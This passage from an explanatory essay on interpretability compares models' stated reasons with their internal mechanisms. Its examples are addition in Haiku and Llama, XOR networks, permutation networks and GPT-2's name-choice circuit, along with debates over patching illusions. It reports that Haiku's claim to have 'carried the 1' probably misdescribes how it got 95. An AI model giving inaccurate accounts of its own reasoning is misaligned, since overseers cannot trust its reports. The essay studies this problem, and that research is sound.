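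Some researchers infer carries from mistakes instead. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) assumes that models usually add the digits in a column correctly, so it treats a digit that is one too low as a lost carry. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), the errors occur at difficult carries called close carries. If a model fails at each of these independently with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and this formula often matches the observed mistakes. But a model that never carries could make the same mistakes. If Haiku had estimated 36+59 as about 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is also the answer that forgetting to carry gives.

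Haiku's explanation that it "carried the 1" to get 95 is probably false. Haiku has a method that doesn't need a carry, and the swaps in other large models give little reason to expect one. But a carry is still possible, because nobody has run the swap on Haiku and attribution graphs miss parts of the computation.

### A bag of heuristics or a clock

Two other accounts of addition also leave out the carry, but seem to disagree about almost everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models use no single procedure. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic operations, using numbers that each model reads as one token.

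They first used activation patching to find a circuit in Llama 3 8B. To check it, they replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages and measured how strongly the model still favoured the right answer. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 means averaging every activation in the model and 1 means leaving the model intact. Within the circuit's later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce the right answers.

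Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it makes numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one rule. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. Each rule makes many wrong answers more likely as well as the right one, but more of the rules contribute to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

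Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, do describe a procedure. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of the time. They found that the models represent a number *a* by its position on a line and on four circles. A circle with period *T* has the coordinates

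cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*)

and the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalized helix.

Addition then works like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at position 6 and 59 is at position 9. Moving nine steps on from 6 takes the hand past 0 to 5, the last digit of 95. A person would carry the 1 when the hand passes 0, but the clock doesn't record the full turn. The circle with period 100 puts the sum at 95, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart there, so noise in the model might turn it into 93 or 97. Together, the first circle gives the last digit and the second gives the approximate sum, much the same split as in Haiku.

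To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then patched in an activation calculated from the helix for the original number. In GPT-J this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. They also found that attention in GPT-J brings the two numbers to the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

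The two papers probably disagree because they describe the model at different levels. The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because both papers studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the model represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons do with them. If a neuron is active for sums ending in 5, its activity can be described both by a rule and by a wave with period 10. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with combinations of such waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

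The accounts conflict over whether the neurons carry out one coherent procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, so their evidence is stronger for the helix than for the clock. They suggest that this step uses identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, and they accept that the clock may be one of several methods working together. The evidence for heuristics is also limited, because Nikankin and colleagues could count only the rules they had thought to define.

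Other results are closer to column addition. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2. Replacing the units neurons' values for 347+231 with those from 261+512 should change the answer from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced the intended answer for 51 per cent of sums when they targeted the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. Such a model's claim to have added the ones and the tens would be partly right. But these experiments left out carries, and Dalton notes that patching the same mechanisms failed to adjust carries properly.

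Arora and colleagues looked for Haiku's addition features in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and found neurons for both the last digit and the tens digit of the sum. The tens-digit neurons track the finished answer, so they don't show that the model uses the school method. For 36+59 that digit is 9, whereas column addition would first produce 8 and then add the carried 1.

This work, published in 2026, extends the account of Haiku's computation to a second model. The evidence that Haiku's explanation doesn't match its computation is much narrower, since Lindsey and colleagues report a single exchange with Haiku, which was released in 2024.

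### Working written before the answer

Haiku explained its answer after giving it, so the explanation can't have helped to produce the 95. If a model writes out its working first, "carry the 1" becomes part of its input for the rest of the response, which may depend on those words even if the model has no internal carry.

Researchers can test whether the model uses the carry it writes down by editing that text. If they change the working to say "carry 0" and the model then answers 85, it was using the written carry. If it still answers 95, it either didn't use the working or detected the mistake.

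In a related test on Olmo 3, Dalton blocked the model from attending to parts of its written working as it continued. Blocking only the line that used a carry disrupted the relevant digit about as often as blocking a random line. The model could probably recover the carry from the previous line, where it had calculated it. When Dalton blocked both lines, the final model's digit changed significantly more often than when two random lines were blocked. The model therefore seems to rely on these lines, but perhaps not only for the carry, because blocking them also disrupted other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing.

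*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) reaches the conclusion in its title after similar causal tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, using arithmetic problems with several steps. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the working that a model writes before its answer.)

"I carried the 1" can therefore be a more accurate account when a model writes out its working than when the same model answers at once. Dalton could disrupt Olmo 3's sums by hiding the written carry, but could rarely control them by swapping the internal one. The written working still doesn't explain how the model did each small step, such as adding 6 and 9.

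A written carry also does not show that the model needed to write one. In Dalton's comparison, writing out the working raised the final model's accuracy by only 6.2 percentage points over answering directly, so the model could solve many of the sums without doing so.

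## Small logic networks: several correct descriptions of one computation

The two accounts of addition in GPT-J may both be right because they describe the model at different levels. But two accounts at the same level can conflict and still pass the same tests. Researchers have studied this problem in networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. A common example is a network trained on XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

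These networks can't explain themselves, but suppose one that computes XOR could. It might say, "I checked that at least one input was 1 and that they weren't both 1," or, "I checked whether only the first was 1 or only the second was." Both describe a correct way to compute XOR, so we can't tell from the truth table which one the network uses.

### Two procedures for XOR

The inputs are X and Y. The one-but-not-both procedure computes "at least one" and "not both", and outputs 1 if both results are true. The either-alone procedure computes "only X" and "only Y", and outputs 1 if either result is true.

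| X | Y | At least one | Not both | Only X | Only Y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An interchange intervention can distinguish the procedures if it uses two inputs that differ in the intermediate values of only one of them. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) differ in "at least one" and "not both", but "only X" and "only Y" are 0 for both. Suppose a researcher runs the network on (0, 0) but replaces the value of "at least one" with its value from (1, 1). Both conditions of the one-but-not-both procedure now hold, so that procedure predicts an output of 1, although the original outputs were both 0. The either-alone procedure predicts that swapping its intermediate values between these inputs leaves the output at 0.

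The reverse is true for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). If the researcher runs the network on (0, 1) but replaces the value of "only Y" with its value from (1, 0), both intermediate values in the either-alone procedure are 0, so it predicts 0. The one-but-not-both procedure has the same intermediate values for both inputs, so it predicts 1 whichever values the researcher swaps.

All of this assumes that the researcher knows which part of the network to swap. When the researcher has to search for that part, several explanations can succeed at once.

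### Thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of a mechanistic account single out one explanation. They call this property identifiability, after the statistical term for a model whose parameters can be uniquely determined from data. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched it in two ways.

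In the circuit-first search, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each of these circuits layer by layer, looking for logic gates, such as AND or OR, whose values fitted the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 interpretations in total.

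The algorithm-first search starts with a formula for XOR and looks for neurons that could represent its intermediate values. A match counts only if every interchange intervention gives the predicted output. Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas on this network. Both had matches that passed this test, 159 in total.

Networks with wider hidden layers had more explanations. Increasing the width from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement of a formula. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

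Nobody can run the full search on a large model. As a partial check, Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

### How different are the explanations?

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list the placements in full. Of the 56 formulas they tested, four passed, and all four are versions of the one-but-not-both procedure. One requires that "at least one" and "not both" are true. Another uses the same neurons and expresses the same condition with the values reversed, requiring that "both" and "neither" are false. The other two compute XOR in this way and then add a redundant check that at least one input is 1.

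Describing neurons as logic gates also creates some of the ambiguity. In one circuit from this network, a neuron computes "not both" if activations above −0.003 count as 1, and "neither" if the threshold is 0.321. For both descriptions to be correct, the activation must be highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are, which means it tracks how many inputs are 1. The search allows only two values per neuron, so it returns two interpretations where one description with three values would be enough.

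The disagreement about location is harder to dismiss. In the same network, a researcher can assign "at least one" to either of two neurons, and either assignment passes every swap test. Méloux and colleagues count these as incompatible explanations because they give different causal pathways. I think the two findings are compatible, since each correctly predicts what happens when a researcher swaps a particular neuron's value. They conflict only if someone adds that one of these neurons is the only place where the network computes "at least one". Interpretability researchers often refer to "the circuit" for a task, as Méloux and colleagues document.

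### Why a flexible map can fit any procedure

The searches above assigned variables to whole neurons. Sutter and colleagues, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if an alignment map can transform the activations in any reversible way before the researcher makes a swap. They proved that for any algorithm that solves the task, some map then gives perfect interchange intervention accuracy, under five conditions:

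- The possible inputs form a list, even if it never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own place in the right order, with room to spare in every layer.
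- The network already solves the task.

In the proof, the map carries out the algorithm's computation. Suppose a network meets these conditions and computes XOR. The map rewrites each activation in new coordinates, chosen so that each one alone identifies the input. A researcher then runs the network on (0, 0) and replaces one coordinate with its value from (1, 1). No real input produces the resulting mixture, so the map can translate it back into any activation that the network doesn't otherwise use.

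For this mixture, "at least one" predicts 1 and "only X" predicts 0. Whichever algorithm the researcher is testing, a map can translate the mixture into an activation that makes the network output the predicted answer, but the two algorithms need different maps. Each map is in effect a lookup table of its algorithm's predictions, and the network only has to turn the chosen activation into an output.

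The condition about lost information matters because it can rule out an explanation. Consider a network with two hidden neurons, where the first computes X + Y and the second computes X + Y − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The output is the first minus twice the second, which gives XOR. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce the activations 1 and 0, so no map, however flexible, can recover "only X" from this layer. The explanation "I checked whether only the first was 1" would be false of this network.

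Researchers will rarely refute a language model's explanation so easily. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely keep all inputs distinct when their weights are random. They also passed 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network of another type and found no two with the same activations. Information that a model never uses can therefore remain in its activations, and a flexible map can extract it.

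### Perfect scores from untrained models

The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", with the correct answer "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. This example is ABBA because the names, including the answer, run "Juana, Kristi, Kristi, Juana".

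They trained a flexible, non-linear map on a million swaps and tested it on new sentences. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most complex map scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage of training. A linear map scored nearly 100 per cent only in the fully trained model.

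The same thing happened on a smaller scale with a network that takes four lists of numbers and decides whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. A linear map scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the third layer no longer contained the relevant variables. A non-linear map scored nearly 100 per cent in every layer, but it also scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

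In practice, even the flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. One algorithm, which stores an exact copy of the first list as its intermediate variable, scored about 50 per cent however flexible the map was. A map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99 per cent on those examples, so it could memorize the answers, but it did not generalize to new inputs. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too simple to represent the solution in their proof.

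The Pythia experiment tested the map on new sentences that reused names from the training sentences. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. The map now failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100 per cent and the linear one scored fairly high. The perfect scores on untrained models therefore seem to have depended on familiar names, and testing with new names was enough to distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

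### Limiting the maps and adding tests

Testing on new names is the most convincing reply to the dilemma, because it exposes maps that have memorized particular inputs. But neither this nor the tests of Alpaca with new price bounds establish that a trained model uses the variable.

A common alternative is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. An explanation can then fail, as it mostly did when Dalton used a rotation to search for the carried 1. The restriction assumes that models store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store information that way. Most searches have used linear methods, so their failure to find non-linear variables is weak evidence that none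 exist.

Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view because the linear map's score rose along with the model's own performance, but they admit they can't justify this intuition formally. According to *Parasite Features*, rotations can miss meaningful variables, while more flexible linear maps are more likely to produce parasite features, such as the one through which gender controlled the choice between "is" and "are". The paper recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, then checking whether the result is a parasite.

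The dilemma has a precedent in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical object, even a wall, runs almost any program if we can freely choose which physical states stand for which program states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* connects their arguments to the problem of unrestricted maps, and its answer depends on which operations on the physical system we allow as evidence.

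Researchers can also use more kinds of intervention. Suppose a network has two parallel pathways, each enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing either pathway alone will pass the usual test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that adding interventions on single components leaves only one valid explanation in this case. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends assigning each variable to a separate part of the system, penalizing explanations that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. It cautions that these measures reduce the problem but don't remove it.

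Méloux and colleagues found that favoring simplicity by choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject an otherwise valid account.

### Evidence from language models

Small logic networks may exaggerate how often one computation has several correct descriptions, since a language model uses each neuron for far more tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested this in pretrained language models from three families. For each question, the researchers tested every subset of a group of neurons that seemed to produce the answer. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. This suggests that researchers should check a model's confidence before using a single circuit to judge its stated reason.

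Some variation in the circuits comes from the researcher's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven aspects of the analysis, each within defensible limits, and obtained different circuits. These circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so we can't treat them all as equivalent descriptions of one mechanism.

Granularity also affects what we can learn from a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and perceptrons, stayed much the same across inputs but overlapped heavily between unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one input to another. If a stated reason describes how a model handles a task in general, a neuron circuit from one prompt may be too narrow to test it, and a component circuit may be too broad.

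Méloux and colleagues suggest that we might also accept several explanations. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets us do so reliably is good enough. Whether a stated reason is true is a separate question that depends on whether the accepted explanations agree about its content.

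### Shuffling cards: matrices or positions

Research teams have disagreed, for example, about another kind of small network, which learns to combine permutations, or rearrangements of a fixed number of items. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another has the same result as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to name the one that results. Mathematicians call the full set of shuffles a group, and combining two of them group multiplication.

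Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks do this by multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix ρ(*a*) to each shuffle *a*, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. On their account, the network works as follows:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) for the two inputs.
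2. It multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, it multiplies ρ(*ab*) by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, called the trace, is largest when undoing *c* puts every card back where it started, which means that *c* is the right answer.

For addition on a clock face, the matrices are rotations, and the computation becomes the clock procedure that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for language models. Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in their main network's output scores. The network's tables for encoding shuffles could have had 120 independent dimensions but had only 17, exactly the number the two representations require. The researchers also reported finding the product matrices in the hidden layer, and removing the parts their account identified destroyed the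 network's performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found that the neurons respond to cosets, which here are sets of shuffles that share a property, such as moving the card in position 5 to position 1. One type of neuron can test whether the combined shuffle has this property by adding two numbers:

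| Position of the card between the shuffles | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added if the earlier shuffle moves the card from position 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Added if the later shuffle moves a card from here to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the earlier shuffle moves the card to position 2 and the later one moves a card from position 2 to position 1, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. The total is 0 only when the two positions match, so a total of 0 means the card ends up in position 1. Similar neurons for the other pairs of positions provide enough information to identify the whole shuffle.

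The two accounts can predict almost the same output scores. The simplest matrix for a shuffle of five cards has a 1 on its diagonal for every card that stays in place. The trace in step 3 is then the number of cards that *ab* and *c* put in the same position, which a network could also find by comparing positions. The main representation that Chughtai and colleagues found gives this number minus 1. Their finding about output scores therefore can't show whether the network multiplied matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. They could find the matrix products only for the one-dimensional sign representation, which records whether a shuffle is odd or even.

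Stander and colleagues' best evidence comes from changing the neurons in 128 trained networks. Each neuron normally replaces a negative total with 0, which makes some wrong positions look like a match. They made the neurons output the absolute value of the total instead, so that only a real match gives 0. Average accuracy rose from 99.99 to 100 per cent, and the loss, the measure of error used in training, fell. The coset account predicts this improvement, whereas the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

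*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports structure that both teams had missed. The matrices in these networks rearrange a small set of points. For shuffles of four items, for example, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron compares a pair of points, so the weights contain traces of the matrices, but the network uses them to track where the points go. On this account, both teams had described part of the mechanism.

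To test their explanation, they turned it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network. Trying every input would give the exact accuracy, so the explanation is useful only if it makes the proof faster without making the guarantee much weaker. For shuffles of five items, the program ran three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. For the other 55 per cent of networks, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof method is too crude.

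Researchers still use the language of both cosets and representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that approximate cosets explain how networks handle both clock addition and permutations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) and *Math for AI safety* (2026) describe the networks in terms of representations. *Math for AI safety* adds that the representations a network uses vary between training runs, so a correct account of one network may not apply to another trained on the same data.

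### Judging a reason when several descriptions fit

Suppose one of these networks could have said in early 2023, "I kept track of where each card went." A researcher who had only the matrix account might have marked this as false, but later work suggests that the statement would have been roughly right. A mismatch with one valid description counts against a reason only if the two predict different results for some intervention and the network behaves as the description predicts. The researcher also has to test for the variables in the reason itself, because finding a variable for "at least one" in an XOR network doesn't show that the network has no variable for "only Y".

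A stated reason can also be better supported than any one detailed account of the circuit. The XOR network with four successful formulas has twelve placements of the intermediate values, which differ in which neurons matter. All twelve support the explanation "I checked that at least one input was 1 and that they weren't both 1", because it doesn't specify any neurons. If the surviving accounts had been split between the two procedures, the same explanation would have been in doubt. Counting the accounts on each side would not resolve this doubt, because the search can count one idea several times.

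A match found through an unrestricted map is very weak evidence for a stated reason. The reason "I worked out the order of the names" would have scored 100 per cent even on a Pythia model with random weights. A researcher who uses a flexible map therefore needs the same controls as the Alpaca study, including a rival procedure that gives the same answers. If the rival scores just as well, the test hasn't shown which procedure the model used.

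## Choosing a name: when patching gives a misleading account

Language models are too large for researchers to check every possible circuit. They use patching to find one circuit and then score it, and either step can mislead them. The best-studied example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Suppose a model does so and explains, "John was already mentioned as the giver." (The explanation is invented, because researchers have mostly studied this task in GPT-2 small, which is too weak to explain itself.)

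### How GPT-2 small picks Mary

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the choice of name to 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, the units in its attention layers. They measured the logit difference, the logarithm of the odds of "Mary" over "John". It averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

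To find the heads, they replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes to later parts of the model. Working backwards from the answer, they arrived at this account:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position.
2. Two other groups do the same job by a longer route. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", and induction heads at the second "John" use it to find that word.
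3. At "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) collect this information from the second "John" and make later heads attend less to the first one.
4. Name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it into the answer.

The last two groups are negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over if researchers remove the name movers.

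The evidence is stronger for some groups of heads than for others. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover head attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's five most likely outputs over 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. They skipped some planned checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They also found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the name to avoid and its position, and that the position has the larger effect, so GPT-2 is doing something closer to "skip the second name" than "skip John".

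### Repeated name or giver

The stated reason is that John was already mentioned and is the giver. The circuit supports the first claim, since it detects a repeated name, but none of its groups identifies who is giving. The two claims can't be tested separately on the original sentences because the repeated name is always the giver.

Wang and colleagues also tried passages with an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. John is still the only giver, but both names now appear twice before the answer. GPT-2 gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4 per cent of these passages, up from 0.7 per cent without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was only 0.4 per cent. Repetition therefore affects the choice in a way that John's role as the giver doesn't explain.

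But GPT-2 still preferred "Mary" in over three-quarters of the sentences that repeated both names, and the published circuit doesn't explain that either. GPT-2 might use John's role as the giver, or something simpler, such as which name came last. Another useful test would still repeat John's name but change his role, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John was handed a drink by". If GPT-2 preferred "Mary" just as strongly, the preference wouldn't require John to be the giver. Until someone runs such tests, the phrase "as the giver" is unsupported but not refuted.

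### A patch through a disconnected unit

A single direction could represent whether the repeated name came first or second, so the position signal is a natural target for a finer search. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a search can find a direction that changes the answer when patched, even though it lies in a part of the model that normally contributes almost nothing to the answer.

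They explain the problem with a toy network that takes a number *x* and has three hidden units: h₁ = *x*, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = *x*. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals *x*. The first unit is disconnected, so changing it never affects the output. The second is dormant. It is 0 for every input, but changing it would change the output. Only h₃ carries *x* to the output.

Now suppose a researcher runs the network on *x* = 1 and patches in the value from *x* = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines h₁ and h₂:

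1. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) for the base input and (5, 0, 5) for the source.
2. The average of h₁ and h₂ gives each activation's position along the direction. It is 0.5 for the base and 2.5 for the source.
3. The patch raises the base's average to 2.5 without changing h₃ or the difference between h₁ and h₂. It does this by adding 2 to both h₁ and h₂, which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

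This is the output for *x* = 5, so the direction appears to carry *x*, even though h₃, the unit that normally carries *x*, still holds 1. The patch used a difference in a disconnected unit to change a dormant one.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

The layer 8 perceptron in GPT-2 small is a likely place for patching to give a misleading account. It has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the hidden units have no effect on its output. It also lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

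Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name order in these hidden units and another in the model's whole activation after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in whether they said "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". A successful patch should make the name movers attend to the wrong name. The table shows the percentage of Mary's logit lead over John that each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means John is ahead on average.

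| What the researchers patched | Share of Mary's lead removed | Answers switched to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the layer 8 perceptron | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole activation after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in that activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

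The perceptron direction removed nearly half of Mary's lead, yet patching all the hidden units slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect depended on its disconnected part. The direction in the whole activation hardly depended on such a part, and Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful. (For that direction, they counted as disconnected anything that three name movers don't use to decide where to attend.)

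Researchers could find a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the perceptron's weights with random ones, so a strong effect doesn't show that the original perceptron plays a part in the task.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Patching one direction in a perceptron could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching the whole perceptron had a negligible effect, and patching the direction stopped working when they removed its disconnected part. They also showed that these patches are closely related to a method that edits facts by slightly changing a model's weights. This may explain why the method can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

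### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. The Alpaca study's team and two others disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), arguing that real representations naturally include variation that later parts of the model ignore, so relying on a disconnected part is not a fault.

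To show this, they apply the test to h₃ in the toy network, the unit that is supposed to be correct. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves 2h₂ + h₃ unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with what remains gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

That figure depends on the direction's length. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. If we rescale it, the patch gives the full 5. But the suspect direction, (1, 1, 0), also gives 5 after the same treatment, because removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the suspect direction gives 2.6, which is more than the correct one gives. The test therefore can't identify the right direction in the toy network,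 although the reply's calculation doesn't show this in the best way. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where it gave very different results for the two learned directions.

The two teams also disagree about whether the perceptron direction's effect is large enough to matter. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search found nothing, because the direction switched only 4.2 per cent of answers, whereas their Alpaca experiments typically scored around 85 per cent. They add that halving a model's lead can mean very little, for example when the probability of the right answer falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average lead was much larger, with odds of about 33 to 1. Reducing the logarithm of those odds by 46.7 per cent lowers them to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect even if the answer rarely changes.

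Wu and colleagues have a better case on factual recall than on the name experiments. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce the answer for the other fact in the pair, and it may not work for facts outside the pair. The name experiments don't have this weakness, because they tested on new names and sentence templates.

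The remaining dispute is about what counts as the model's own computation. In the toy network, patching activations from the run on *x* = 5 into the run on *x* = 1 changes the output by −4 along (1, −1, 0), and by +4 along either (1, 1, 0) or h₃. Patching all three at once changes it by the sum, +4. We can say that the network copies *x* once, through h₃, or that it adds *x* twice and subtracts it once. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary in the toy network.

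They argue that it is not arbitrary in GPT-2. If these directions were real parts of the computation, nearly every perceptron between two communicating parts of the model would have to contain effects that cancel almost exactly. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also considers exact cancellation unlikely in practical models. So "illusion" seems a fair word for the perceptron direction, if we accept perceptrons and attention heads as the right units for an explanation.

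Removing a disconnected part won't expose every misleading direction. Sutter and colleagues treat the illusion as a special case of the parasite features discussed with price comparison. These features can also combine two directions that the model does use, but for unrelated purposes. In one of their tests, the map controlled a text's sentiment using information about whether the text was about food or entertainment.

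### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

A simpler precaution is to patch the whole activation at the same place. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) mapped the effects of patching at each layer and region of the sentence in six small models. Patching whole activations had no clear effect at 4,630 locations, but distributed alignment search found a direction with a significant effect at 4,300 of them.

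A part can have a larger effect than the whole when the remaining parts push the output back, as (1, −1, 0) does in the toy network. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to training that rewards the largest possible effect. When they trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting both effects. If patching the whole activation at a location does nothing, they recommend not treating a learned direction there as evidence that the model uses that location.

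This check measures the size of an effect, so it can't show whether the direction means what the researcher thinks. In the toy network, the suspect direction and the whole activation both change the output by 4, so the direction passes the check. In GPT-2, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7 per cent compared with 123.6 per cent).

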